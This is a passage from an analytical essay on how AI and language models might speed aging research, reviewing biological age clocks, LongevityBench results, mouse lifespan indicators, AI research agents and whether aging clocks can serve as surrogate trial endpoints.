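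*Large language model-based biological age prediction in large-scale populations* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested a general language model pretrained on text. The researchers gave it ordinary health examination reports, asked it to estimate each person's overall age and the ages of individual organs, and checked the answers in six population studies. The review *Functional, molecular, and digital measurements of biological age* reports a C-index of 0.757 for death. This was higher than the scores for telomere length, a frailty index, epigenetic age scores and conventional machine learning. The model worked from prompts, so the researchers needed data on deaths only to check its estimates. Its medical knowledge came from text, which draws on many earlier studies that followed patients for years.

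This is good evidence for the optimists, because a general AI system can apply existing medical knowledge to a new group of people with little or no new follow-up. But according to the review, the estimate summarizes a person's clinical condition and is not a model of how aging works. Diabetes and high blood pressure on a report are already known to mean higher risk. If a new drug slowed aging without changing anything on the report, the estimated age would stay the same.

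Transfer can also work between tissues. In *CheekAge, a next-generation epigenetic buccal clock, is predictive of mortality*, Shokhirev, Kramer and colleagues (2024) applied a clock trained on more than 8,000 cheek samples to stored blood from two groups of Scots, born in 1921 and 1936. Nearly half of the sites the clock uses were missing from the blood data. Even so, each standard deviation increase in the clock's output was associated with a 21% higher death rate, and the clock predicted mortality better than first-generation clocks, which are designed to predict calendar age. This example meets both conditions for transfer, because cheek and blood cells evidently share some of the relevant changes, and the death records made it possible to check whether they did.

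Researchers are starting to have enough blood protein data from people with known outcomes to manage without pretraining. *Translating cellular aging clocks into disease risk prediction* (2026) describes work by Ding and colleagues, who linked more than 7,000 proteins to over 40 cell types and used data from 60,000 people to build aging clocks for the different types. The clocks predicted brain disease, cancer and death up to 15 years ahead. In the blood marker example, borrowing the general figure would reduce the typical error only from 0.50 to 0.45 points for researchers who had followed 400 patients themselves. UK Biobank's planned protein measurements could therefore improve protein clocks more than a larger pretrained model would.

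Better models may also be limited by how precisely methylation tracks calendar age. *Bridging Sequence and Graph Structure for Epigenetic Age Prediction* (2026) tested a new neural network on 756 samples. It was more accurate than the three alternatives in every age group, but its average error grew from 0.17 years in the youngest group to 7.2 years in people aged 80 and over. The paper attributes this to random changes in methylation that build up over a lifetime, and concludes that better model design alone can't remove the limit. That is plausible, although comparing four models can't rule out that another design would do better. The limit may also matter less than it seems, because an 80-year-old whose methylation looks much older may really be less healthy.

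### Small models against large ones

Hussain (2026) reported in October 2026 that specialised models can match or outperform larger AI systems, in an article titled *Smaller AI models challenge ‘bigger is better’ thinking in longevity research*. The Abu Dhabi team of Insilico Medicine, a drug discovery company, led the research. Insilico Medicine (2026) had announced the underlying paper, published in *Cell*, in September. The paper introduced LongevityBench, a set of tests in which language models use biological data for tasks such as estimating how long a person has left to live and judging whether a mutation lengthens life.

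*The End of Aging Clocks*, an interim report from the project, describes one of the specialised models. Its developers further trained Qwen3-14B, an open language model with 14 billion parameters, on methylation, protein, clinical and gene-activity data. The resulting model's average error in estimating age from methylation was 4.34 years, lower than that of the clock developed by geneticist Steve Horvath. The report concludes that a single model of modest size can match or replace separate aging clocks.

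Replacing dozens of clocks with one model would be convenient, but the comparison is an easy test. Horvath's clock, published in 2013, is a linear regression on 353 sites. *Biological Age Predictors* gives the clock's error in the original validation data as 3.6 years. Wilczok lists a neural network from 2021 with an error of 3.2 years. The samples differ, so these figures can't be used to rank the models, but they show that age could be estimated from methylation to within about four years long before language models were used for it.

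Xu and Chen (2026), in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, give the most useful outside check on small models. They tested a much smaller, 1.7-billion-parameter model from the same project on LongevityBench questions with a fixed set of answers. They compared it with the general Qwen3-14B, which is about eight times as large, and with always giving the same answer.

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
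| Small model tuned on aging data | 63.1% |
| Best single answer, given every time | 53.9% |
| General Qwen3-14B | 20.3% |
| General Qwen3-14B with automatically improved prompts | 54.0% and 54.5% |

The small tuned model beat the large general model by 43 points, but it would beat a strategy of giving the same answer to every question by only about 9. On the questions about death, "Yes" was usually correct, and the general model gave that answer only 16% of the time. The two improved prompts raised its score mainly by getting it to answer "Yes" in 95% and 98% of cases. The 9-point advantage is therefore a fairer measure of what the tuned model learned from the aging data. It shows only that the model does better on these questions, and Xu and Chen state that nothing in their study is evidence about the biology of aging.

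They also report that in an earlier test of the same small model, the software had been sending the model the correct answers along with the questions. Repeating the test on new questions didn't expose the mistake, because every repetition went through the same software. Transfer learning has a similar weakness, because checking a pretrained aging model on more data of the kind it was trained on can't reveal an error that all those data share.

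A newer model helps separate the effect of size from that of training. Inquisitr's *Ingenix releases Thalamus Decision, an open-source AI model* (2026) describes Thalamus Reasoning, a model with 9 billion parameters from a Warsaw startup. It ranked first among 29 models on LongevityBench, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, a much more general model that is no longer Anthropic's strongest. Most language models receive methylation data as text, whereas Thalamus converts each profile into a short series of numerical vectors. Its average error in predicting age was 3.36 years, compared with 12.9 years for the best model that used the same base but received the data as text. Because the two models are the same size, the difference must come from the training or the form of the input.

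Thalamus also beat the best conventional predictors, which are not language models, but only on 8 of the 14 tasks. The conventional predictors matched or beat it on the other six.

Larger models can still be better when they have enough data. *Generating and decoding methylated DNA with a Human Epigenetic Foundation Model* compares versions of the Pleiades model with 90 million, 600 million and 7 billion parameters, trained on 1.9 trillion tokens of human DNA, including its methylation. Larger versions performed better on every task. The tasks, such as finding the stretches of DNA that control genes, did not involve health or lifespan, but the result agrees with the findings from health records, where increasing model size helped when the amount of data also increased. Small models currently do well in aging research largely because their developers trained them on relevant data, and developers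 could train large models on such data too.

### From one species to another

If aging works similarly in all mammals, data from short-lived animals could replace some of the missing long-term human data. The strongest evidence that mammals share some aspects of aging comes from the universal pan-mammalian clocks. Researchers built these from 11,754 methylation arrays covering 59 tissue types and 185 species. A single formula estimates age in all of these species, with a correlation above 0.96 between estimated and true age.

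Dividing age by the longest known lifespan of the species is one way to compare mice and people. By this measure, a two-year-old mouse is roughly equivalent to a 61-year-old person, because mice can live for about four years. The clocks depend on DNA sites where methylation changes with age in many species. Such shared changes would be very unlikely if aging were only a collection of accidents that differed from one animal to another.

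The correlation is weaker evidence of precision. Because the species have very different lifespans, a formula could reach a high correlation partly by separating old whales from old mice, whereas a doctor needs to distinguish one 60-year-old from another. More important for choosing drugs, a change that many species share does not necessarily cause aging. Dogs, chimpanzees and people all go gray, so a clock based on gray hair would work to some extent in all three. Hair dye would lower the clock's age estimates without extending their lives.

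The clocks do better than gray hair on this point. People whose methylation looks old for their age have a higher risk of death. In mice, restricted diets and mutations that weaken growth hormone signaling, both known to extend life, also lower the clocks' readings. These results suggest that the clocks measure something related to health in both species.

However, the mouse results show that a clock can register a treatment in the species that received it. Predicting a treatment's effect in another species is harder. To test whether a clock can do this, a researcher would have to use its response to several treatments in mice to predict how the same treatments affect health or survival in dogs or people, for example, and then check the predictions. The set would have to include treatments that failed. It would also have to be reasonably large, because someone tossing a coin has a 1 in 32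 chance of getting the direction right for every treatment in a set of five, but only about a 1 in 1,000 chance in a set of ten.

Markov Bio's formula for combining mouse and human data used a number, t, for how well one carries over to the other. The pan-mammalian clocks suggest that t is high for estimating age. They don't measure t for drug effects, and there is no reason to assume it is the same. A drug has to be absorbed, reach its target and avoid harming other organs, all of which can differ between species even if their methylation changes with age in the same way.

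### Simulated cells

In a more ambitious form of transfer, developers try to build a model of how cells respond to changes in general. They pretrain it on gene activity in millions of cells, then use it to predict the effect of switching on a gene or adding a drug. If the predictions were reliable, an AI researcher could screen thousands of possible treatments without growing any cells.

In 2025, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders tested this in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*. They compared five foundation models and two other neural networks with very simple methods. One test used an experiment in which biologists had switched on 100 genes in leukemia cells, one at a time, and also 124 pairs of genes. The models saw all the single changes and half of the pairs, and then had to predict the other half. The simple method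 just added the effects of the two genes:

change from A and B together = change from A + change from B

Every neural network had a larger error than this sum. In a second test, the models had to predict the effect of changing a gene that was never changed in the training data. None consistently beat a linear model, or even a prediction that every gene has the average effect.

However, how well a model compares with a simple method can depend heavily on how researchers score the predictions. Suppose a treatment changes 20 genes out of 1,000 by 2 units each. Predicting no change at all gives an average squared error of 0.08. A model that identifies all 20 changes correctly but has a random error of 0.3 units on every gene scores slightly worse, at 0.09, even though a drug developer would much prefer its predictions. The 2025 result is a strong reason to be wary of claims that such models outperform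 simple methods, but it doesn't prove that the models had learned nothing useful.

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also found that pretraining their linear model on ordinary cells helped only a little, while pretraining it on another cell type's responses to genetic changes helped much more. This fits the blood marker example, because data on altered cells match the task more closely than data on ordinary cells, however plentiful. The Arc Institute, a research organization in California, used the same strategy in 2025 for a model called State, which it trained on more than 100 million altered cells. Its developers reported that, on large datasets, State was over 30% better at telling the effects of different changes apart. Progress here seems to depend on running many more experiments, which is possible because cells respond within days.

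Cells can't go through decades of aging within days, so models of how cells age need data from other sources. Gladstone's *New AI Model Predicts How Cells Age* describes MaxToki, which Christina Theodoris's team at the Gladstone Institutes, a research center in San Francisco, trained on nearly 170 million cells from healthy people aged from birth to over 90. The model learns to predict how gene activity in a given type of cell changes over a lifetime, rather than treating each cell as an isolated snapshot.

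But measuring a cell's gene activity normally destroys the cell, so researchers can't measure the same cell when a person is 50 and again when they're 70. MaxToki has to connect cells from younger people to cells from older people, much as optimal transport connected methylation samples from different age groups. Its predictions can therefore contain the same errors, and researchers could detect them only by sampling the same people years apart.

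MaxToki could still help choose treatments. It could suggest genes that make old cells resemble young ones, and a laboratory could test that prediction fairly quickly by altering those genes in cells. But neither MaxToki nor the laboratory has data on whether people with such cells would live longer.

### From predictions to treatments

Transfer has clearly helped with one of the three uses of data, which is training. CpGPT fills in missing measurements, a clock trained on cheek cells predicts mortality from blood samples, and a language model estimates risk from a health report. The pan-mammalian clocks are another example, because each fits one formula to data from 185 species.

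The evidence that transfer helps people choose treatments is thinner, partly because researchers rarely check. *A comprehensive review of artificial intelligence as a catalyst in aging research* (Mahbub, Safaeian and Sohrabi, 2026) examined 55 studies that used AI to study aging in yeast, worms, flies, mice and humans. Only 3% of them, or about two studies, tested their findings in living organisms. Small datasets and a lack of comparisons between species were also common problems, and Mahbub and colleagues recommend treating such findings as hypotheses. The review covers all kinds of AI, so it doesn't show that pretrained models choose badly.

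A direct test would not be very expensive. A pretrained model and a simple regression could each pick 50 compounds from the same list, and a laboratory that didn't know which method had picked which compound could test them all in cells or worms. If more of the pretrained model's picks worked, the model would have improved the selection, even if nobody understood why. Models of altered cells, such as State, are probably the closest to passing such a test because they learn from the effects of interventions. A test of cross-species clocks would have to include at least two species.

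In a trial to prove that a drug works, a model's prediction from other data is worth about σ²/τ² participants, where τ is the typical difference between a drug's real effect on health and the predicted effect. Researchers don't yet know a new drug's real effect, so they have to estimate τ from a series of earlier drugs with both predicted and measured effects. Doctors have such a series for blood pressure drugs, but nobody has one for drugs that slow aging. A pretrained model might predict the effect of the first such drug very well, but no one could tell whether the prediction was worth ten thousand trial participants or none.

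## Experiments in cells and short-lived animals

Nobody knows of a drug that slows human aging, but several extend life in mice. The Interventions Testing Program (ITP), funded by the US National Institute on Aging, gives candidate drugs to mice at three laboratories and records how long the animals live. Fourteen drugs or combinations have extended life in at least one sex, while most of the others have not. These results can be used to test the argument that AI could get around much of the data problem by obtaining data that are quick to collect and predict long-term results.

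Even in mice, a lifespan study takes three to four years and costs $100,000 to $300,000, so a measurement in one-year-old mice that predicted the result would save a lot of time.

### Twelve changes in long-lived mice

Austad, Kaeberlein and Miller (2026), in *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs*, propose twelve such measurements. Their September article reviews earlier experiments, most from a single laboratory group, that compared ten kinds of long-lived mice with ordinary mice of the same age and sex. One kind ate a restricted diet, and five each had a mutation in a single gene. The other four received rapamycin (a drug that suppresses the immune system), acarbose or canagliflozin (both diabetes drugs), or 17α-estradiol (a compound related to the hormone estrogen). The table groups the main changes by where they occur.

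| Place | Change in long-lived mice |
|---|---|
| Fat | More UCP1, a protein that helps cells burn energy as heat, and less inflammatory activity in immune cells |
| Muscle | More FNDC5, the source of a hormone called irisin that may cause the changes in fat |
| Liver | More GPLD1, an enzyme that may improve thinking after exercise |
| Brain | More of two proteins that seem to protect brain cells and help new ones grow |
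| Several organs | Less activity in mTORC1, a pathway that controls growth, and in two other signaling pathways |

Most of the diet and drug treatments began when the mice were four months old, and the researchers looked for the changes eight months later, using only 10 to 20 mice of each sex per group. Austad and colleagues estimate that screening drugs this way would be about four times as fast as a lifespan study and cost a twentieth as much. They compare the indicators to a car's speedometer and most measures of biological age to its odometer, which shows a difference in speed between two cars only after they have driven for a while.

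The best evidence linking the indicators to lifespan comes from Ames dwarf mice, which have a mutation that stops them making growth hormone and live over 40% longer than usual. Six weeks of growth hormone injections early in life remove their extra lifespan and permanently block the changes in the indicators. The mice still have the mutation, so the indicators must depend on something other than the gene. But growth hormone affects so much of the body that it might have altered the indicators and the lifespan separately.

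The researchers chose the indicators because they differed across these ten kinds of mice, so the same mice can't also be used to test them. The closest thing to a test on a new treatment comes from a diet low in the amino acid isoleucine, which also extends life in mice and produced similar changes in the mTOR pathway and one of the other signaling pathways. Rapamycin is a known exception, because it extends life more than any other single drug in the program but does not raise UCP1 in white fat.

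Nobody has yet shown that drugs that fail to extend life leave the indicators unchanged, or that ordinary mice with better readings live longer. The second claim is hard to test because researchers can measure only two of the published indicators in blood. The others require tissue, and if researchers kill a mouse for its tissue at twelve months, they can't find out how long it would have lived.

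### Tests on treatments the model had not seen

A stricter test appeared in November in *Multi-tissue metabolomic signatures of five longevity interventions converge on ergothioneine* (Badenoch, Fiehn and colleagues, 2026). The researchers measured small molecules in blood plasma and six other tissues from male mice that had received one of the same four drugs or a restricted diet for eight months. They trained a machine-learning model on untreated mice and four of the five treatments, then used it to estimate how much the fifth would extend life, repeating this for each treatment and tissue. The model gave significantly higher estimates for treated mice than for untreated ones in 33 of 35 comparisons. The two exceptions were for acarbose, in the brain and the kidney.

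This is evidence that different life-extending treatments have something in common. But the seven tissues came from the same groups of mice, so the 35 comparisons are closer to five independent tests than to 35. The result also doesn't show that the model can distinguish treatments that extend life from those that don't, because all five extend life in males. Any drug or diet might cause similar changes after eight months. Badenoch and colleagues think this unlikely and are now testing drugs that don't extend life.

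Early results in female mice are discouraging. Canagliflozin and 17α-estradiol do not extend females' lives, yet models trained on females distinguished treated from untreated mice in six of the seven tissues for canagliflozin and three for 17α-estradiol. For the three treatments that do extend females' lives, the models succeeded in only one or two tissues each. Badenoch and colleagues suggest that three effective treatments were too few to learn from, or that the other two drugs improve females' metabolism but also harm them in some way. The second explanation is plausible for canagliflozin, which is about three times as concentrated in old females' blood as in old males'. But a drug screen has to detect such harm too. Canagliflozin shortened the lives of females that started taking it at 16 months.

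Suppose a laboratory screens 100 drugs and 15 of them would extend life, roughly the success rate in the ITP. If the screen passes 80% of the drugs that work and 20% of those that don't, it will select 12 good drugs and 17 bad ones, a success rate of 41%. But if the screen responds to almost any long-term treatment and passes 80% of both kinds, it will select 12 good drugs and 68 bad ones, and the success rate will still be 15%.

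More capable AI could help design a better screen, but it would have few examples to learn from, even in mice. The effective sample size for this question is the number of treatments, and giving each treatment to more mice doesn't increase it. The ITP's failed drugs are therefore valuable training data if researchers measure the same molecules in mice given those drugs.

Ergothioneine, an antioxidant that mammals get from food, was the only molecule that ranked among the model's most informative in three tissues. It might help mice live longer, or it might only be a sign that their intestines absorb nutrients better. Researchers could test whether it extends life by adding it to the diet of ordinary mice and waiting to see how long they live.

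### What AI researchers have found so far

The agents that picked out ouabain identified more than 500 drugs, genetic changes and other interventions that seemed to lower biological age in mice. Ying and colleagues tested one of them, ouabain, in a three-month experiment on new male mice that were 20 months old at the start.

The effect on frailty was the clearest result. The improvement in heart function is less informative, because a heart drug should make the heart pump more blood whether or not it slows aging. Signs of brain inflammation were lower in the hippocampus but not in the cortex. The experiment did not measure lifespan.

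Ouabain was also a fairly safe choice. The archived data came from an experiment in which other scientists had given it to old female mice for 13 weeks, and earlier work had already found that it improved immune and physical function in old mice. The new experiment showed benefits in males too. The agents still had to find ouabain among tens of thousands of comparisons, but that was much easier than predicting the effect of a drug that nobody had given to an old animal.

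The agreement with the DrugAge database is also weaker evidence than it seems. Earlier studies reported that two of the five matching drugs, metformin and nicotinamide riboside, extend life in mice, but according to Austad and colleagues, the ITP could not reproduce those results. They also see no evidence yet that language models choose drugs better than the experts who nominate candidates for the ITP. Fewer than one in five of those candidates extend life.

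The agents ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which are far less capable than today's models, so newer agents might choose better. The scoring rules would still limit them. A candidate lost 50 points if its result contradicted well-established aging biology and could gain 30 for a convincing mechanism. The penalty helps filter out errors, but it would also lower the ranking of a surprising discovery.

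Researchers have used Co-Scientist, a Google DeepMind AI system that generates scientific hypotheses, to study aging in human cells. The Context's *Co-Scientist moved the bottleneck in aging research, it didn't remove it* describes its use in the laboratory of Omar Abudayyeh and Jonathan Gootenberg, which switches thousands of genes on or off and observes how cells respond. Co-Scientist searched tens of thousands of papers and proposed more than 20 genes that might make aged cells more youthful. Laboratory tests confirmed two. Co-Scientist also helped interpret the results of a large experiment in days, which can take a researcher six months.

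The time saved is impressive, but the success rate is hard to judge without knowing how many of the other genes the laboratory tested, or how many of a biologist's own picks would have been right. DeepMind's account omits the names of the two genes and the size of their effects. The work shows that AI can speed up the search for candidates, but no animal tests followed, so it is still unknown whether these genes affect aging in a living body.

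Few other AI projects have got as far as animals. In the review by Mahbub and colleagues, 3% of studies included tests in living organisms. That is strikingly low, because 43 of the 55 studies concerned yeast, worms, flies or mice, where such tests are relatively easy. The figure somewhat exaggerates the problem, since some of the studies only aimed to automate tasks such as counting worms or recognizing their age from images, and those tools can be useful without extending an animal's life.

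### Choosing better experiments

An AI researcher could also make up for slow data by learning more from each experiment. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured this ability on eight open-ended problems. Each AI model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, ran the experiments. The study measured how much computing time a model's experiments needed to match the best human score on each problem, which at least two experts had attempted.

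Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 models tested. It was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much per run. The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores have continued to double about every 15 months, as they did before.

All eight TasteVal problems came from AI research, not biology. It seems optimistic to expect three mouse studies designed by Opus 5.5 to teach researchers about as much as seven designed by an expert, which is what would happen if the model's advantage carried over completely. A TasteVal run lasted at most 120 hours, and the model could change direction after each result. In a lifespan study, researchers may wait three years to learn that the first idea was wrong, so success depends more on background knowledge and less on quick correction.

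### How many mouse studies fit in ten years

If each round again takes d years to design and T years of waiting, the number of successive studies that fit in ten years is 10/(d + T), rounded down. Suppose a lifespan study ends when the mice would be 42 months old, and mice of the right age are always available. If treatment starts when they are four months old, the wait is 38 months.

Starting treatment later in life shortens the wait for results. Most of the drugs that extend lifespan in the ITP still do so when mice start them at 16 to 20 months old. NIH's *GLP-1 treatment late in life extends lifespan in animal model* (2026) reports that semaglutide, a drug for diabetes and obesity, also extended life in older, healthy mice.

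| Type of study | Wait for results | Studies in ten years, six months of design each | Studies in ten years, one month of design each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifespan, treatment from 4 months of age | 38 months | 2 | 3 |
| Lifespan, treatment from 20 months of age | 22 months | 4 | 5 |
| Early indicators, treatment from 4 months of age | 8 months | 8 | 13 |

Over ten years, faster design adds only one lifespan study but five indicator studies, so it helps much more when results also come quickly. Eight months may not be the minimum, because nobody knows how soon the indicators change after treatment begins.

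Researchers would still want a full lifespan study of the best drug. If each study took one month to design, they could run nine rounds of indicator studies and then a lifespan study within the ten years. The risk of leaving the lifespan study until the end is that, after nine rounds of choosing drugs for their effects on a few proteins, researchers might have a drug that changes those proteins very well but doesn't extend lifespan. They would discover this sooner by running some lifespan studies alongside the indicator studies.

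### Automated laboratories

In *AI teaches a bitter biology lesson*, Albergotti (2026) expects robots with dexterous hands to take over work such as handling mice and slicing tissue. AI systems would then design experiments, run them day and night, and use the results to design the next ones. He argues that trial and error on an industrial scale will work better than elegant theories because so much of the body is beyond human understanding.

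Lab robots could greatly increase the number of experiments that run at once. They would do less to shorten each experiment, because human cells divide only about once a day and automation doesn't make mice age faster. Robots also still lack dexterity, and Jacob Kimmel of NewLimit told Transformer that engineers can't yet reproduce anything like the human hand.

Automation is most promising in organisms that are small and short-lived. The worm *C. elegans* is a millimeter long and lives for about 20 days, so about 180 successive lifespans fit in ten years. Austad and colleagues describe a project that aims to test a million treatments on worms within a few years for under $5 million, or less than $5 per treatment. Mahbub and colleagues describe a chip with 1,100 tiny traps, each holding a single yeast cell, and an AI system that counts how many times each cell divides before it dies. In these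 organisms, AI can measure lifespan directly instead of relying on a substitute.

Some of what researchers learn this way applies to other species. If a gene affects lifespan in either yeast or worms, it is nearly five times as likely as other genes to affect lifespan in the other, although more than a billion years of evolution separate the two. Rapamycin extends life in both worms and mice. But a worm screen would probably miss acarbose, which works by slowing digestion in the mammalian gut. Austad and colleagues report that there are too few data to estimate how often a drug that works in worms also works in mice. Researchers could estimate this by giving mice a random sample of the drugs that succeed in worms, along with some that fail.

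### From mice to people

Results don't always carry over even from male mice to female mice. Nine of the ITP's fourteen successful treatments extended life only in males, although different doses might remove some of the differences between the sexes. This is a reason not to assume that a drug will work in people because it works in mice.

Mice also tend to die of different causes than people do. About 80% of the mice in the program die of cancer, so a drug that only prevented cancer could extend their lives considerably without making Ana's stroke any less likely. Rapamycin seems to do more than prevent cancer. Treated mice examined at 22 months had less age-related tissue damage than untreated mice in nine of ten categories, including heart, liver and tendon damage, although only five of the differences were statistically significant.

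Experiments since the 1930s have shown that calorie restriction extends life in rodents, but the longest test of whether a mouse result holds in primates was inconclusive. Two groups studied calorie restriction in rhesus monkeys between 1987 and 2017. The restricted monkeys lived longer in one study but not in the other, perhaps because the comparison monkeys in the second study ate a different diet and weighed less than those in the first. Human evidence is also weak. People who have chosen to eat very little for years are healthier than overweight, inactive people, but show few obvious advantages over people who are equally lean for other reasons.

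Kimmel also told Transformer that there is no practical way to scale up "lifespan of primate" measurements. A laboratory with ten times the money can follow ten times as many monkeys, but it must wait just as long to learn how long they live. This is a strong argument against training a model on primate lifespans or improving a drug through repeated primate studies, but a weaker one against using a few such studies to check a prediction, which would take far less data.

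Dogs are a possible compromise because they age faster than people but share their homes, and many receive good medical care. A randomized trial called TRIAD is testing whether rapamycin extends the lives of pet dogs, and it is designed to detect a 9% change in lifespan. If rapamycin works in dogs, as it does in mice, the case for similar effects in people will be stronger. Researchers could then also check whether the indicators from mice change in dogs that go on to live longer, and test cross-species clocks in the same way.

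To find similar indicators in people, Austad and colleagues suggest taking blood from several hundred healthy adults aged 55 or 60 and again ten years later. Researchers would then look for molecules in the first sample that predicted how fast each person changed. Finding these indicators would therefore require the same kind of long-term data that they are meant to reduce the need for. UK Biobank's stored pairs of samples may shorten the wait, and an AI system could search the protein measurements from those samples as soon as they become available. Only a trial could then show whether a drug that changes an indicator also changes how fast people age.

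## Human trials that measured aging clocks

Amodei guesses that aging research most needs "non-Goodhart-able" biomarkers, ones that drugs can't improve without slowing aging. A valid surrogate endpoint based on such a biomarker would save more time than any other proposed substitute for waiting. Raghav Sehgal, who led the comparison of 51 human studies, says in *Comparing the Responsiveness of Epigenetic Aging Biomarkers* that validated biomarkers could show which treatments work "in a few years or even months" instead of decades.

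### When the clock becomes the target

Amodei's word refers to Goodhart's law. The British economist Charles Goodhart noticed in the 1970s that statistical patterns tend to break down once a government uses them to steer the economy. The usual short version is that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

An aging clock can be a good guide to health as long as nobody is trying to change its reading. In untreated people, a high reading usually has ordinary causes, such as smoking, inflammation or failing kidneys. A company that screens thousands of compounds for their effect on the clock may find some that slow aging, but it will also find some that change the clock's inputs without slowing aging. GrimAge2, for example, includes an estimate of CRP, the inflammation marker that had no detectable effect on lifespan in genetic studies. A drug that lowered CRP and changed the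 methylation pattern that tracks it could make people look younger on this clock without helping them in any other way.

The more drugs a company screens, the more the clock will overstate the benefit of the drug that scores best. Suppose each drug's effect on a clock is the sum of a real slowing of aging and a change in the clock's inputs that is unrelated to aging. Both average zero across drugs, with standard deviations of 0.5 years for the real part and 1 year for the unrelated part. On average, only a fifth of any fall in clock age is then real (0.5² / (0.5² + 1²)). The best-scoring of 10 drugs will lower clock age by about 1.7 years, of which 0.3 is real. The best of 1,000 will lower it by about 3.6 years, of which 0.7 is real.

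The clock is still useful for choosing a drug, because the larger search does find a better one. But the exaggeration has doubled, from 1.4 years to 2.9, so the company can't use the reading to prove how much good the drug does. The problem is also relatively mild here because the company only picks from existing drugs. An AI system that designed molecules specifically to lower the clock reading might produce the irrelevant change much more easily than the real one.

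### What a surrogate has to do

Before an aging clock can replace strokes and deaths as the outcomes measured in a trial, researchers need to know that it predicts such outcomes and that treatments can change it. They also need to know that, across many trials, the size of a treatment's effect on the clock predicts the size of its effect on outcomes.

Several clocks predict death, as they did in the Tuscan study. But a clock can both predict outcomes and respond to a drug without being any use as a surrogate. In this diagram, each arrow means "causes":

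- bodily damage → clock reading
- bodily damage → stroke
- drug → clock reading

Damage raises both the clock reading and the risk of stroke, so people with high readings have more strokes. The drug lowers the reading but doesn't affect the damage or the risk of stroke, so just as many people have strokes as before. A useful drug would reduce the damage, which would in turn lower the reading. Even then, the reading could be misleading if the drug also caused strokes in a way the clock didn't measure.

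A similar mistake led to the deaths of heart patients. After a heart attack, people whose hearts produce many extra beats are more likely to die. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed these beats very well, so doctors expected them to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, whose main results appeared in 1991, compared the drugs with a placebo in patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The extra beats were a sign of a damaged heart, and the drugs could set off a fatal rhythm.

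To guard against this, researchers compare many trials that measured both the marker and the outcome. For each trial i, let mᵢ be the treatment's effect on the marker and HRᵢ the hazard ratio, the rate of the outcome in the treated group divided by the rate in the comparison group. They then fit

log(HRᵢ) = a + b × mᵢ + error

For a good surrogate, the slope b is clearly different from zero, the errors are small, and the intercept a is close to zero, so a drug that doesn't change the marker doesn't change the outcome either. Each trial counts as a single data point, however many patients it had. With five trials, a marker unrelated to the outcome has about a 5% chance of showing a correlation of 0.8 or more in the hoped-for direction. With twenty trials, the chance is about 1 in 90,000.

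### How clocks responded in 51 studies

There is now much better evidence on whether treatments change aging clocks. Sehgal and colleagues brought together 51 studies of drugs, diets, exercise, supplements and medical procedures in a database called TranslAGE. They calculated the same 16 clocks for every study, so that nobody could report only the clocks that showed favorable results.

*When to Trust Epigenetic Clocks* re-examines three small trials in which participants had become younger according to one clock. The trials tested eight weeks of diet, exercise and supplements, two years of folic acid and vitamin B12, and 18 months of a low-carbohydrate diet with exercise. Applying more clocks to the same data gave contradictory results. Chance alone can make a treatment appear to work on some clocks and not others. If a useless treatment has a 2.5% chance of significantly lowering the age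 measured by any one clock, and the clocks vary independently, it will do so on at least one of 16 clocks about a third of the time. Real clocks are correlated, which lowers that figure, but it is still easy to find one that makes a treatment look effective.

Averaged over all 16 clocks, 19 of the interventions in TranslAGE lowered biological age, five raised it and the rest had no significant effect. After correction for the number of tests, 13 of the reductions and three of the increases remained significant. Drugs had the largest average effect, diet and exercise had a smaller one, and supplements and medical procedures had no clear effect on average. Sehgal and colleagues equate an effect size of 0.2 with roughly one year on several widely used clocks. By that conversion, the average drug effect of 0.09 is less than six months, and the average for diet and exercise is about two months.

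Clocks designed to predict death or the pace of aging responded more consistently than clocks designed to predict calendar age. DunedinPACE fell in 16 studies and rose in one. But the most responsive clock depended on the treatment. GrimAge2 fell in 8 of the 14 drug studies but changed in only one of the 15 studies of diet and exercise, while DunedinPACE fell in 8 of those 15. In their own review of human trials, Johnson and Sinclair found that even the most responsive of the commonly used clocks, GrimAge, changed significantly in only 38% of the interventions for which it was measured.

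Two kinds of treatment gave especially consistent results. Drugs that block TNF, a molecule that promotes inflammation, lowered readings on nearly all the newer clocks by similar amounts, both in people with arthritis and in people with inflammatory bowel disease. Two versions of the Mediterranean diet lowered readings on similar sets of clocks in healthy people. The five studies of senolytics, drugs meant to kill senescent cells, gave inconsistent results. Readings rose on some clocks and fell on others, and one clock moved in opposite directions in different studies.

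Sehgal and colleagues treat agreement between clocks as a sign that an effect is genuine. Agreement makes a statistical fluke less likely, but clocks can agree because they share inputs. TNF blockers reduce inflammation, and GrimAge2 partly measures inflammation through CRP. Sehgal and colleagues acknowledge that such clocks may be responding to better health or less inflammation rather than to slower aging.

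Their method of grading the clocks is open to a similar objection. They reasoned that every intervention in the database was meant to reduce biological age, so a responsive clock should fall when all the results are pooled. But nobody knows which of the interventions slow aging, and a clock that fell after every treatment, including the useless ones, would get the best grade. The clocks showed no significant shift in four control datasets and rose after events thought to speed up aging, so they do not fall regardless of what happens. But the main analysis compared the same people before and after treatment, without an untreated group, so some of the change could be recovery that would have happened anyway, especially in people who were ill when they joined a study.

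Clock readings fell mainly in sick people. In the ten studies of people with a diagnosed disease, a noise-reduced version of PhenoAge fell by an average of 0.32, or about a year and a half. In the 41 studies of healthy people, no clock showed a significant average fall after correction for multiple tests. A trial in healthy 50-year-olds might therefore find very little change in a clock even if the drug worked.

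Quitting smoking, which adds years to many smokers' lives, significantly lowered only one of five newer clocks that are relatively free of technical noise. Severely obese people who have gastric bypass surgery tend to live longer than similar people who don't, but the operation lowered none of the five clocks. It did lower the metabolic part of SystemsAge, a clock that scores eleven body systems separately, by 0.43. Sehgal and colleagues suggest that a general clock can average away a benefit in only one system.

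That may be right, or the studies may have been too small or too short. But testing eleven separate scores also gives researchers eleven chances to find an effect. If a surrogate could fail to show the benefit of quitting smoking, a company that relied on it might abandon a good drug.

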